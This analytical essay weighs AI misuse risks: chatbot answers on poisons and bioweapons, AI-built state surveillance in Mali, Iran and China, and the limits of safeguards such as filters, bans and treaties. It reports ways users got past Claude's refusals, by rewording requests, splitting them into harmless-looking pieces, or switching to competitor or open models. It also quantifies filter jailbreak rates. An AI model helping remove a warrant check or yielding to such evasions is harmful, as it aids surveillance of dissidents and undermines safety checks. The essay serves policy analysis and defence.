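In July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the requests surged after OpenAI made the chatbot more capable in the summer of 2025. Pearl reports that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the requests were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". The instructions were reportedly simple enough for a high-school student.

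OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible real-world danger, so it presumably did not see these that way. No American law directly requires such reports, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), although a bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would require companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

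The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers.

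Some accounts of the investigation overstate the evidence. CybersecAsia describes the answers in general as "detailed, workable", but the reviewers called only some of them accurate, and nobody has published what share that was. Even an expert can't be sure that instructions work without trying them. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, experts discussing other chatbot tests cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

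Someone who wants to poison a relative needs only a small amount and doesn't have to spread it through a city, which was the problem Aum never solved. AI might therefore lead to more individual poisonings without making a large chemical attack much more likely. These murders would be a serious harm, but they would not meet any of the published thresholds for a catastrophe.

The figure of "hundreds" is not a reliable basis for estimating how many people want to attack. Some of those who ask are probably students, novelists or merely curious, which makes the figure too high, but OpenAI can count only the requests it notices, which makes it too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. If a chatbot had 500 million users and 500 of them asked about such weapons, they would be one in a million. That is the same as the rate of attackers invented for the earlier calculation about a million capable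 people, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support that rate.

According to Inc., a business magazine, Indian authorities arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to attack crowded places with a toxin made from beans, and The Indian Express reported that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. This appears to be the Gujarat ricin plot that Bergen describes, in which nobody managed to use the poison. The chat history may help prove what the doctor intended, but it is weaker evidence that AI made the plot possible. Jihadists were trying to make ricin nearly twenty years before ChatGPT existed, and the suspect had a medical education.

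### Misuse that leaves no record

A company can monitor only its own service, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what someone does with it on a private computer. The police may learn of it only if they seize the machine. One of the Chinese users in Anthropic's report connected his air-defence software to a model he ran on an internal network. Anthropic could see what he asked Claude but not everything he did with the other model.

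Bans also have limited effect on organised users. The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which other model the platform used or whether that model answered.

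The known cases are unrepresentative of misuse as a whole. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated, since skilled ones can make their requests look innocent. Monitoring probably misses careful attackers more often, which makes attackers as a group look less capable than they are. But a company that publishes only its most striking cases makes misuse look more advanced than it usually is.

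Anthropic also has a stake in how people read its report. It uses the biological cases to argue that companies should offer their most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users, and it competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude. These interests are no reason to think it invented anything, but outsiders have to rely on its judgement of how dangerous the biological work was, because it withholds the names of the institutions and countries and some of the scientific details.

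### Why guns and bombs may matter more

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction. Terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Many attacks fail because the attackers are incompetent or organise them badly, and better information could prevent some of these failures. Brobst therefore expects AI to contribute to terrorism mainly by making conventional attacks more effective.

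He compares pairs of attacks to show how much more effective attackers could become. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people, by his count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. Attackers in San Bernardino killed 14 people, while those in Paris killed 130. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. He also imagines militants using AI to translate the manual for a captured Russian machine gun that none of them can operate.

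The comparisons do not show that a chatbot would close the gap. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers had military training, and the Boston bombers already had written instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, so more written advice might not have made up for their lack of experience. The machine-gun scenario is more convincing because it resembles former Boko Haram members' accounts of fighters using AI to identify and troubleshoot captured weapons.

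Research on how terrorists adopt technology mostly supports Brobst. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the common view that violent extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. Glazzard and his colleagues, in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, treat using AI to develop innovative methods of attack as a theoretical possibility. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich's interviews suggest that adoption can be faster than many experts assumed, but they also fit the view that terrorists will use new tools to get better at what they already do.

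AI can cause more deaths by making common attacks slightly more effective than by making rare ones much more effective. Suppose that terrorists kill 5,000 people a year with conventional weapons and that AI makes these attacks 5% deadlier. An extra 250 people would die each year. AI would have to lead to about 19 additional chemical attacks the size of the Tokyo subway attack every year to cause as many deaths.

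The same reasoning is weaker for pathogens. If AI added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of someone starting an epidemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, four times the figure for conventional attacks. Companies that put biological weapons ahead of bombs may have their priorities right even if Brobst is correct about which attacks are most likely. Putting chemical weapons ahead of bombs is harder to defend this way, unless AI could make them far deadlier than any that terrorists have used so far.

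## How governments use AI to watch people, and what it does to dissent

Governments already use AI to watch tens of millions of people, so the evidence about surveillance is more direct than the evidence about chemical weapons. AI companies have caught officials and contractors building surveillance systems, and economists have measured what happened to protests, arrests and public spending in places that bought the technology. These two kinds of evidence hardly overlap, because the economists mostly studied facial recognition and police databases up to about 2021, while the companies' cases involve the language models of 2026.

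### Xinjiang, and a recruitment campaign in Syria

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, built the best-known system of this kind and aimed it mainly at Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected officers to the system's central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combined personal records with data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and flagged people for officers to investigate. People could be flagged for lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. The system took a great deal of labour to run, because officers had to visit homes, ask questions and type in the answers.

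In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against Uyghurs abroad that needed far fewer people. The user, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, wanted to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with other software, and Claude turned them into profiles of people who might be open to pressure, for instance because they were short of money or still had relatives in Xinjiang. Claude also drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation, but it assisted at every stage of the campaign.

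A relative in Xinjiang is useful as leverage only to someone who can get the Chinese authorities to act. This suggests that the user had a connection to the state, but Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### The interception system in Mali

Anthropic's report covers notable rather than typical cases on one company's service, but it gives unusual detail about what each user built. In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption.

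Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from this component. The system can keep the data indefinitely.

Claude did the work of the engineers, but it could not provide access to the phone networks or the national identity registers, which the state already had the power to demand. The platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers and uses a different language model to analyse the dossiers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. A ban can stop a user who needs Claude every day, but not one who has already used it to build a system that runs without it.

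Anthropic reports no refusals in the Mali case, and does not say how many dossiers the service has produced or whether any led to an arrest. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so the people in those dossiers have good reason to be afraid.

### Analysts and engineers in Iran and China

In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts. One unit had offices across the country and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build an interface for a central case-management system called Arman. Files in Arman included a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action".

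One human analyst, spending ten seconds on each tweet, could read them all in about 11 working weeks. AI reduced the effort enough that the unit could do this whenever it wanted.

The other unit, in Qom, relied on Claude for software engineering. Its main product was a browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but secretly collected the identities of social media users. Claude refused both units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. But a request to fix a browser extension looks much like ordinary programming, and Anthropic acknowledges that many requests for surveillance software got through.

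In one of the Chinese cases, an operator used Claude to produce dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each dossier followed a template that included a section on scandals and other weaknesses officials could exploit. Anthropic says that many teams of analysts once did this work, and that a single office with an AI assistant now produced thousands of investigations a month. It doesn't say how many analysts there were, so readers cannot tell how much labour the office saved.

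Users of another group of accounts worked on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. A city cyber-police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau automated its briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau also asked for the meeting point, route and finish of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

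A third user in this group produced a report that named ten private citizens for "control". It assigned them to categories such as close monitoring, coercive questioning, and interception before they could take a complaint to higher officials. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* attributes the choice of targets to the Chinese government, but Anthropic's case study connects it to a police academy student. Claude first refused to write the report, then complied when the user reworded the request. Anthropic does not say whether the police acted against any of the ten.

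| Case | Labour that AI replaced, by Anthropic's account | Refusals that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mali: national interception platform | A team of software engineers | None |
| Iran: tweets and case files | Analysts and interface designers | Explicit profiling and propaganda requests |
| Iran: browser extension and other tools | An engineering department | The same, but many software requests got through |
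| China: religious dossiers | A team of analysts | None |
| China: ten names for "control" | An analyst's reading and drafting | An initial refusal, which rewording overcame |
| China: recruitment in Syria | Arabic speakers and specialist staff | Several requests, including covert interrogation |

Claude refused most reliably when users said openly what they wanted. Another Iranian user was building spyware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran, and Claude refused nine of the user's ten openly malicious requests. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces that each looked harmless.

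Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. None of these users had access to the company's most powerful models. Klein also said some users switched to open-source models when Claude's safeguards got in their way.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

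The cases show how much work AI saves a security service, but they don't measure its effect on dissent. The best study of that effect is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

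When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases of police AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This alone doesn't prove that unrest caused the purchases, because something else, such as fast economic growth, could lead to both protests and new technology.

The team used the weather to separate these explanations. Thunder or heavy rain can influence whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it is unlikely to affect police purchases in any other way. If police buy more AI after unrest that the weather helped cause, the unrest is probably the reason. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

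Whether the AI then reduced protest is harder to establish. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether protest-prone weather had a smaller effect in places where the police already had more AI. Their main result is roughly

effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

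with everything in standard deviations and police AI counted from the average. In a prefecture with average police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from practically no reduction to about a half.

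The effect was larger where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, with a reduction of more than half. Cameras alone did not suppress later unrest. This fits the idea that protesters used to be protected because police had too few people to watch the footage, rather than too little footage. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs.

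The purchases were not random, so some other feature of these prefectures might explain the result. If well-run local governments simply bought more technology and had fewer protests, AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should have had a similar effect, but it had no clear effect. Past unrest did not explain the pattern either. These checks make the police explanation more convincing, but they cannot rule out every other tactic that police adopted along with the software as the cause.

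The study counts events in the news, and many were minor, such as a threat to boycott something. The team counted all police purchases from these companies, so some of the contracts may have been for ordinary equipment. The effects are also local and short-term. Reducing the response to the weather by a quarter in one prefecture is far from preventing a national uprising. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

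The purchases also helped the companies. A firm that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49%, and some of them were for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so police spending on repression at home in effect subsidised products that other governments could buy.

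### Exports to other governments

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) identified 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Unlike American exports, China's leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies.

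Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual. The lower figure could plausibly be due to chance. But the pattern did not appear in mature democracies, or in imports of other advanced technologies or American AI, and imports of Chinese surveillance AI had not been rising before the unrest began. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, which suggests that these governments were buying whatever might help them keep control.

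The technology's effects after it arrived are much less clear. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese AI during unrest also saw a larger decline in the fairness of their elections. Beraja and colleagues do not treat the imports as the cause. A government that plans to rig elections may buy surveillance software as part of that plan, and might have rigged them without it. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less certain.

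Of 21 countries that imported an above-average amount of Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports had no effect, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that they help such regimes last. The data on these deals also doesn't show whether the systems worked or what buyers used them for.

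### More arrests and less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, suggests how rulers use the information. A dictator knows that some citizens would organise a revolt but not which ones, since people who fear arrest hide their opinions. He can arrest people more or less at random, which angers everyone, or spend money on welfare and public services so that moderate critics don't join a revolt. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest those few and spend less on everybody else.

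China provided a test because it introduced a police surveillance programme, the Golden Shield Project, in some places before others. The first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared changes over time:

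effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it

The calculation removes lasting differences between the two groups, such as one being richer. It is accurate only if both groups would have followed the same path without the system. Their trends before adoption were similar, which is consistent with that assumption. Because pressure to repress might lead a county to adopt the system sooner, Xu also used a second method that accounts for past repression.

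After the first phase, counties with the system spent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. The increase was 3.6% by one estimation method and 11.6% by another. The methods tend to err in opposite directions, so the true figure is probably in between. Some of this money probably went to ordinary crime-fighting. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than in other counties, and the total shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. The extra security spending therefore can't explain the whole shortfall, which supports the idea that officials felt less need to buy people's goodwill.

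After the second phase, pilot counties had an average of about 0.1 more known political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu describes this as almost a doubling. Across all 660 pilot counties, the increase comes to about 63 prisoners a year. That is small for a country of China's size, but the list includes only detentions that outside organisations learned of, and most people who stay quiet out of fear are never counted.

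By 2017, pilot counties and other counties had similar numbers of prisoners again. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras. The other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then. The data cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters because dissidents who have learned to hide can still organise.

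The two Chinese studies are consistent with each other. If police arrest organisers early, there will be more prisoners and fewer protests. A government could then cite the drop in protests as proof that people are content.

### A million false alarms

As in the earlier example of plotters, even very accurate software flags mostly the wrong people when the people it looks for are rare. If a system searched 100 million people for 10,000 protest organisers, detecting 99% of them and wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it would flag 9,900 organisers and about a million other people. Only about 1% of those flagged would be organisers. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten other people flagged for each organiser.

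Such a list is close to useless to a police force that must obey the law, because officers need separate evidence before they can search or arrest anyone. If checking one name took 20 hours, the whole list would take about 20 million hours, or a year's work for more than 12,000 officers. The innocent people they investigated could complain to courts, newspapers and elected politicians.

A repressive police force can block someone's train ticket, call them in for a warning or have their employer speak to them without having to prove anything. These measures cost little per person, and they also deter innocent people, because someone who has received an unexplained warning is less likely to join a protest.

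But even a repressive government can watch only so many people. In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei says the Chinese government's blacklist is equivalent to about 1% of the population, which happens to be the share on the list in the example. He thinks raising it to 2% could overwhelm the system, because people still have to do much of the watching. If he is right, a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 1% would be a problem even for a government that doesn't care about innocent people.

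Language models could raise that limit by checking every name again. A model can write a dossier on each of a million people, as the platform in Mali can on any phone number, so that officers read only the worst cases. But a dossier based on the same records that produced a false alarm may repeat the mistake in more persuasive language.

### Repression before AI

Authoritarian governments repressed people effectively long before they had AI surveillance. Pei argues that China's real advantage is its organisation. The Communist Party has cells in factories, villages and neighbourhoods, and he estimates that as many as 15 million people act as informants. A dissident can wrap a phone in foil to hide from trackers, he says, but has no way of knowing which colleague is reporting to the police. Technology can also be a burden, because cameras need constant cleaning and maintenance, and the local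 governments that pay for 85% of domestic security are short of money.

Some local offices do not have the technology. At a county-level internet-control office in eastern China, the sociologists Zhang, Xu and Liu found a "toothless tiger" that lacked equipment, authority and staff. It relied on outsourced monitoring, organised mass reporting of posts and workers borrowed from elsewhere.

This objection is strong against the idea that AI created the surveillance state, but weaker against the idea that AI makes it more effective. Much of what informants report is irrelevant. Pei told Cheung that only about 3% of what the largest group of informants reports concerns political enemies. He also considers the Chinese system more powerful than East Germany's much larger secret service, because the police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as they turn on a phone. The users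 in Anthropic's cases were using Claude to overcome the kind of staff shortage that the county office had.

Informants may also do a government more political damage than software does. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) describes a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. The results suggested that both kinds of surveillance discourage people from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in one another and to the government's legitimacy. A survey of students is limited evidence of how a whole country would behave, but if the finding holds more widely, a ruler could replace some informants with software and lose less public support.

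Pei's argument is also specific to China. Mali has no party organisation on that scale, and building one would take decades. A consultant with an AI subscription built the interception platform. AI may therefore make the greatest difference to governments that want to watch everyone but have never had enough loyal, competent people to do it, though they would still need police to act on the results.

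### Cheaper repression and permanent rule

Cheaper repression is already a serious harm. It can put more people in prison for their opinions, leave others too frightened to complain, and reduce what the government spends on everyone else. It would become an existential risk only if it helped produce a lock-in that nobody could ever undo, and none of these studies measures whether it does.

The earlier example of a regime with a 2% yearly chance of collapse illustrates the gap between the two. In those invented figures, revolts accounted for 0.4 of the 2 percentage points. If revolts fell by a quarter, as Beraja and colleagues found for local unrest, the yearly chance of collapse would fall to 1.9%, and the regime's median lifespan would rise from 34 years to 36. Even with no revolts at all, the median would be only 43 years.

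Newer AI could be much more effective than the facial recognition of 2019, and revolts could cause a larger share of regime collapses than estimated. But better crowd control cannot by itself remove the other causes of collapse. Xu suggests that surveillance might also make coups less likely, because a ruler who stops protests early depends less on soldiers to put them down. That is plausible, but the county data could not show whether it is true.

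Surveillance also works best against people whom the authorities already suspect. In late 2022, protests against China's Covid lockdowns surprised the government, despite its cameras and informants. Pei told Cheung that the system follows known threats well but cannot foresee unknown ones. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the authorities in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing. An AI system might have noticed the crowds sooner, but someone would still have had to decide how to respond. Pei also points to an older problem, which is that Xi Jinping has to choose future leaders from a younger generation he has barely worked with. A file on each candidate may not be enough for him to judge whom he can trust with his job.

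## Whether existing safeguards already deal with the risk

Chemical weapons are already illegal, and people have spent decades building defences against them. A treaty with 193 member states bans them. Governments control the sale of ingredients, police infiltrate plots, and AI companies block requests for help. An attacker has to get past all of these defences, while the defenders need only one of them to work. If treaty inspections, ingredient controls, police work and AI safeguards each missed one attempt in five, and did so independently, then

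share of attempts that get through = 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/625

On this view, AI may weaken one link in the chain from intent to harm, but the other links will hold.

The answer depends heavily on whether the safeguards work independently. An unlisted chemical might get past an inspector, a customs officer and an AI filter because all three look mainly for known agents. The police would then be the only remaining safeguard, and one attempt in five would get through.

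| Safeguard | Link it can break | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspections | Materials and production on an industrial scale | Groups that declare nothing |
| Ingredient controls | Materials | Unlisted chemicals, and states |
| Police work | Execution, by stopping a plot in time | Lone attackers |
| AI company safeguards | Knowledge | Experts, and users of open-weight models |

### Inspectors and declarations

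The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best against the largest arsenals. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Since states have killed far more people with chemicals than terrorists have, destroying these weapons probably removed more danger than any measure against small groups could.

To stop members from rearming, the treaty lists dangerous chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no peaceful uses, Schedule 2 those that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 those that it uses in bulk. Companies report what they make and trade to their government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. Inspectors visit factories to check these declarations. If one country declares an export of ten tonnes and the buyer's country declares an import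 of eight, the difference is due to either a mistake or missing chemicals.

These mismatches are harder to find than they should be. About 90 governments submit declarations, and the expert group that studied AI for the OPCW found that nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff have to type in the data from these documents. Declarations arrive in six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The group recommends an AI system that would extract the figures, with a person approving each record, so AI could strengthen this safeguard too.

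Governments can still cheat on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after the attack on Ghouta, and gave up the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin near the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

The treaty does less to stop groups like Aum Shinrikyo. It binds governments, which must make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on their territory. In April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack, Japan passed a law against making sarin. A cult would not declare its factory, so inspectors would have no reason to visit. Such laws also work only where a government can enforce them. The Islamic State made mustard agent in parts of Iraq and Syria that neither government controlled, although both countries had joined the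 treaty.

The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) reports growing concern that non-state groups could misuse drug-discovery tools, and says the organisation is examining whether AI could help review countries' draft laws. Better laws would help, but enforcing them against a small group depends on customs officers and police, not international inspectors.

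### Ingredient controls and chemicals on no list

Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon still has to get the ingredients. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* says controls on ingredients have created an effective barrier to non-state groups. Aum bought its ingredients easily before the treaty came into force, and the chlorine bombings in Iraq came to an end. Both facts are consistent with the paper's claim, but neither proves it, and nobody knows how many would-be attackers have given up because they could not buy materials.

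The lists of controlled chemicals change slowly. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the lists. Members voted to add these agents nearly 21 months later, in November 2019, and the change took effect only in June 2020. Modern Diplomacy incorrectly gives the delay in listing them as almost 17 months.

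AI has less of an advantage over the lists of controlled chemicals than it seems, even though software can propose thousands of toxic molecules in a night. Only molecules that somebody can make and use are dangerous, and the 2019 vote added whole families of related chemicals to the lists. One broad entry can cover a very large number of variants, including ones that no chemist has thought of yet.

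A weapon made from an unlisted chemical is still illegal, and Modern Diplomacy accepts that the ban on developing chemical weapons also covers development with AI. It objects that the ban is hard to enforce, because inspectors visit sites and check quantities, which would not reveal a design on a laptop.

The OPCW's expert group suggests adding checks at the design stage. Vendors of synthesis-planning software would verify their users' identities, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test new tools for dangerous abilities before release. The group also wants the OPCW to keep a list of vendors and to give national authorities a list of warning signs. These ideas are sensible, but the OPCW has no power over software companies and can only try to persuade them. Most of the checks also wouldn't cover free tools that people run on their own computers.

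### Police work

Police can stop an attack even when the attacker has the knowledge and the materials. In 173 of the 387 chemical plots in Gupta and colleagues' historical comparison, no one ever used a chemical. Some of those plotters presumably gave up or failed on their own, so police can't be credited with stopping all 173. The Sydney arrests of 2017 are a clearer example of police success. Japanese police failed badly when they left samples from Aum's building untested.

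A plot that relies on a chatbot instead of accomplices is harder to infiltrate, but it leaves a record on the company's servers. That record helps only if someone notices it and reports it to the authorities. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate. OpenAI did not do so when it banned the users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons. A company that reported every alarming question would overwhelm the police with reports about students and novelists, so it has to judge which users are serious, often from a few lines of text.

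### Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also add filters, usually smaller AI models, that read the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users who break the rules.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the most detailed public error rates for filters. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the safeguards, 86% succeeded against a model without filters and 4.4% succeeded against the model with filters. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by about 24%.

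Anthropic then invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four got answers to all eight. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because the participants could adapt when something failed. It also shows that determined people could beat the filters of early 2025. Filters and models have changed since then, so the exact rates are out of date.

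An attacker can try more than once. With a 4.4% chance each time, 16 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one dangerous answer. Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier. If each blocked attempt has a probability b of leading to a ban, and each attempt has a probability s of success, then

P(success before a ban) = s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × b]

If s is 4.4% and b is an invented 20%, a user has about a 19% chance of succeeding before being banned. Someone with five accounts would have a 64% chance. A ban is therefore much more useful if the company can recognise a banned person who returns.

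A novice would need many correct answers to build a weapon. But getting one past the filter makes the next more likely, because the same trick may work again. Developers worry most about a single method that defeats the filter on every question.

False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a filter that refused an extra 0.38% of them would add 380,000 refusals daily. Most of the people affected would lose only an answer, a far smaller harm than a wrongful arrest, but some would be chemists or doctors with urgent work.

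Another limit is that Anthropic aimed its biological filter at novices, which is why it let through most of the two toxin researchers' work. That is reasonable if novices gain the most knowledge from AI, but the filter offers much less protection against a state programme.

Records of real misuse provide a rough check on whether safeguards work. Only one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which somebody secretly copied a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most powerful classes of model. The others involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says that Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may explain why so few cases involved them, but some attackers may have managed well enough with weaker models, and others may have gone unnoticed.

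A ban can also shut down the wrong account. In one of the cyber cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning that account would stop the attacks only until the criminals found another key.

### A pause in new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive described voluntary safety steps the company had taken. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that they included pausing model launches. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main aims were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei (2026) writes in the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part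 2*, that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

These steps fit poorly with the claim that existing safeguards are enough, but they don't show that the filters on current models are failing. Amodei says the training delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Better security would still help prevent misuse, because a thief who copied a model could run it without the company's filters. More capable models also need better filters. If a model's dangerous answers became twice as useful to an attacker, the filter would have to let through half as many to keep the danger the same.

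Only one company has committed to these steps, and it could reverse them. Lotz notes that Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. The company had an interest in looking careful, although holding back a product also costs it money. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor could soon release a similar model with weaker filters. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits.

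### Models that nobody can recall

A filter normally runs on the developer's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that filter, and the developer cannot see the conversations, ban the user or recall the copy. The main safeguard in the download is the model's training to refuse, but users can alter the model. In the 2026 benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, altered open models complied with almost every request.

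An unaltered open-weight model does not necessarily comply with more harmful requests than a closed one. Tech Against Terrorism ranked Falcon3, an open model, among the safest it tested, and concluded that being open or closed did not determine whether a model was safe. Open models also let universities and small companies do research without depending on a few large firms.

The danger depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If a dangerous ability reached open models a year after closed ones, the closed models' filters would delay its spread by a year but would not prevent it. Governments could use that year to tighten checks on materials, since these checks affect attackers whatever model they use. Such checks are a strong defence against chemical weapons because attackers still need ingredients and equipment, but they would be weaker if the model could also find a way to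 make the weapon from ingredients that nobody controls.

Tech Against Terrorism favours safeguards at the points where people evaluate and distribute open models, rather than a ban on them, and it wants governments to track the circulation of altered versions. Developers could also leave dangerous chemistry out of the training data, as *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes. Users could not simply switch off a safeguard built into the model this way, but they could supply the missing information, and the model might become worse at ordinary chemistry.

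### When the government is the user

A government that makes chemical weapons breaks a treaty that other governments have reasons to enforce, but no body like the OPCW inspects how governments watch their own citizens. The state usually writes the rules on surveillance, runs the systems and decides whom to prosecute. In Mali, for instance, the state's intelligence service runs a surveillance platform that bypasses the court orders that Malian law requires.

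In a democracy, though, a court can overrule a ministry, and voters can remove the minister. Legal limits on surveillance therefore work best where judges and elections are independent of the government, and these are the countries where a permanent tyranny is least likely to begin.

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, contains some of the strictest limits. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI:

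- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties
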